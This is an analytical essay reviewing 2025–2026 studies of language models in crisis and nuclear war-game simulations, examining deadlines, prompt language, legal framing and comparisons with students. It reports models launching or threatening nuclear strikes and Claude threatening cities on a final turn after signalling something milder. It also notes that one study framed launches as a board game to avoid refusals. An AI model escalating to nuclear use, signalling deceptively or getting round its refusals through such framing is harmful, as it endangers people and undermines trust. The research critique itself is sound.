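Payne also finds strong support for the idea that shifts in power lead to war, because models in every game about a rising and a declining state talked about acting before it was too late. But in the scenario, the rising state was told that this was its moment, and the declining state was told that weakness would speed its decline. Claude even cited the scenario when it claimed that the opportunity might not return. A better test would be to change the two sides' strength over time, as Tingley did with human players, and see whether the models raise the danger without being told about it.

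### The effect of a deadline

GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between games with and without a deadline. Its most escalatory action in a typical game without a deadline was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically threatened the enemy's cities or escalated further.

A known final round removes the fear of retaliation, so it would have undermined the truces in the trenches. It also makes a losing side reckless if the rules treat every defeat alike. In a contest over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It also mentioned the danger of retaliation in its reasoning, although none could follow the final turn.

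The games without a deadline also had a known last turn, the fortieth, so the comparison is between games with a near end and games with a distant one. In one game without a deadline, Claude used the last turn to threaten GPT-5.2's cities after signalling something much milder.

The change in GPT-5.2's results is probably not just luck. If its six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3 percent of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the ones about a first strike and the survival of the government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the rest of the scenario. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate them.

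Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from a stage of training in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. On this view, training made the model reluctant to escalate, but strong enough pressure could overcome that reluctance. The results fit that explanation, but Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

### Asking for one decision

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test, asking eight models to recommend one course of action at a time. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The rest were about arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and whether it should stop another state from building them. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model each version five times and collected about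 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

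Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In every one of Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the level that Payne counted as nuclear use, but in the benchmark it almost never recommended a nuclear strike. The rules may explain much of the difference. In the benchmark, the models were not told that they had to win, and they could not gain territory by choosing a more forceful option.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and for 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some inconsistency is expected because the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random. But it makes a single answer a poor guide to what a model might recommend, and even five can be too few. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five on a given question, there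 is about a 33 percent chance that five attempts will not produce one.

Payne's study is also small, with 21 games. Three models can form six pairings, counting games against copies of themselves, so seven scenarios give 42 combinations. The 21 games could cover at most half of these, with one game each. Some of what looks like a model's strategic personality could therefore be variation between runs.

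The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea and about 10 percent of those to the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. This could be sensible, since states have different nuclear policies. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But it also means that the models were responding both to the situation and to what they had read about these countries.

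A model that showed restraint in one area did not always show it in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than most of the others. Every model advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of cases. Real governments have sometimes decided to build them, so the models' advice looks more like a rule learned in training than a separate calculation for each state.

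The arms-control questions let a model choose only whether to cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Conditional cooperation made the trench truces stable in Axelrod's model. The original questions did not offer that option, so they may understate how cooperative the models are.

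### Changing the language

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha, which was competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Each model read a scripted history of nine rounds and chose Alpha's move in the tenth and last. A nuclear launch would eliminate Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt contained nothing about deaths or morality.

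Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, tied or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in each language. The table shows how often four of the models launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Tied: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
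| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more restrained in Japanese in at least one situation. The other five models launched most of the time in every language. Touchent calls launching the best move in all three situations. But when Alpha was already winning, it could also guarantee victory by matching Beta's strongest possible move, so strategic reasoning alone doesn't determine what Alpha should do in that situation.

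Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so its word choices might have caused some of the effect. Touchent tested this by keeping the prompt in English and telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With Alpha already winning, Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese, a gap that differences in translation cannot explain. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect, since Sonnet had launched only 40 percent of the time without it.

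Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often brought up moral duty or civilian deaths, and sometimes accepted defeat to avoid those deaths. Touchent's explanation is plausible, but the models almost never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and Gemini's restraint in Japanese came with arguments about military necessity instead of morality.

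### Adding the law

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, changed the prompt's content instead. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 short games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt raised the possibility that the United States would use coercion. In the English-language games, emphasising international law and the Greenlanders' right to decide their own future brought escalation back to near its usual level.

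Two explanations fit this result. The models may have treated the illegality of aggression as another reason to avoid it, as a government that cares about its reputation might. Or they may have taken the paragraph about law as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

Adl and Williams inferred from the models' choices how much weight each model gives to material gain, fairness, norms and other aims, much as economists often infer preferences from choices. But if a paragraph about law can change a model's behaviour so much, these weights may reflect how the model responds to a particular prompt more than any lasting preference.

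### Comparing models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had taken part in four crisis simulations at American universities. The simulations were about the Arctic, the Middle East, a wildfire in the United States, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. For each country or organisation, the players chose one economic, one security and one political action from a list.

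In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent, which is hardly better than chance. Each list had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

The second round was not a fair comparison, however. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while each model had to make every actor's decisions for both rounds in a single answer, without seeing any results. The study also compares the models with one set of student decisions, so it does not show how often two groups of students would have agreed.

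Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round. The models usually gave stability and cooperation as reasons, even for severe actions. In Payne's games, they instead wrote about dominance and the danger of looking weak. This difference suggests that models' explanations match the tone of the exercise, and so are a poor guide to how aggressive the models are.

### Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

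Before the nuclear study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in tournaments where the more successful strategies spread, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. By Payne's summary, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated often but did very badly when surrounded by hostile players. Claude adapted flexibly to its opponents.

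The payoffs from the trench example show why too much cooperation can be disastrous. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, a player that always cooperates gets nothing and gives its opponent 50 points. The same opponent could exploit Tit for Tat only in the first round, so Tit for Tat would get 9 points and its opponent only 14. Unconditional cooperation therefore helps defectors spread by making defection much more profitable than it is against a player that retaliates.

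Payne sees similar personalities in the two studies, with OpenAI's model again too trusting and Google's again ruthless. That would be good evidence of stable tendencies, because the games were very different and the nuclear study used newer models. But GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline does not fit this pattern well, and Gemini, Google's supposedly ruthless model, won only a third of its nuclear games.

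The models' explanations took into account both how long the game would last and what kind of opponent the models faced. These two factors matter most in the theory. Textbooks on the Prisoner's Dilemma also discuss them, and any large collection of training text will contain many such discussions.

### Reasoning, imitation or the prompt

The best evidence that models reason strategically is that some change their behavior when the situation changes but the wording mostly does not. In Touchent's English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched nuclear weapons 90 percent of the time when it was losing and never when it was tied or winning. It used them almost only when nothing else could win. GPT-5.2 launched every time, and launching won every time. In Japanese, it noted in its reasoning that the game did not penalize a launch.

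Payne offers other evidence, including the models' ability to predict their opponents. Two thirds of Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's move, on a scale of more than 1,000. That is impressive only if it beats a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. The models could also describe a danger accurately and then ignore it. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a nuclear attack, but still predicted that its opponent would go no further than a threat.

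The models may also have been imitating text they were trained on. Payne's states closely resembled the two sides in the Cuban missile crisis, down to a young, Harvard-educated president and a premier of humble origins. Payne replies that models copying the Cold War would all have managed the crisis carefully, whereas these three behaved very differently. But Cold War strategists disagreed, and some recommended appearing irrational. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a useful tool, it was also repeating its briefing, which described its character as unpredictable.

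A model can imitate what it has read and still reason, since human strategists learn from books too. The effect of language is harder to explain with game theory. When Claude Opus 4.6 was losing, it refused to launch 57 percent of the time in Japanese, though refusing meant certain defeat. We could account for this by lowering its payoff for launching to reflect a moral objection. But the objection would have to be much stronger in Japanese than in English, and the structure of the game doesn't explain why.

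The models' choices therefore seem to depend on both the incentives and how the prompt describes them. Researchers cannot separate these two effects with an experiment that uses only one prompt. They could do so by describing the same incentives in many different ways, and by changing the incentives without changing the description.

Even a model that reasons well about a game may not treat it as real. Touchent presented the launch as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Their willingness to launch in a game is weak evidence of what they would recommend to a government. Results for one model also may not apply to another. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time in English, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company and generation, never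 did.
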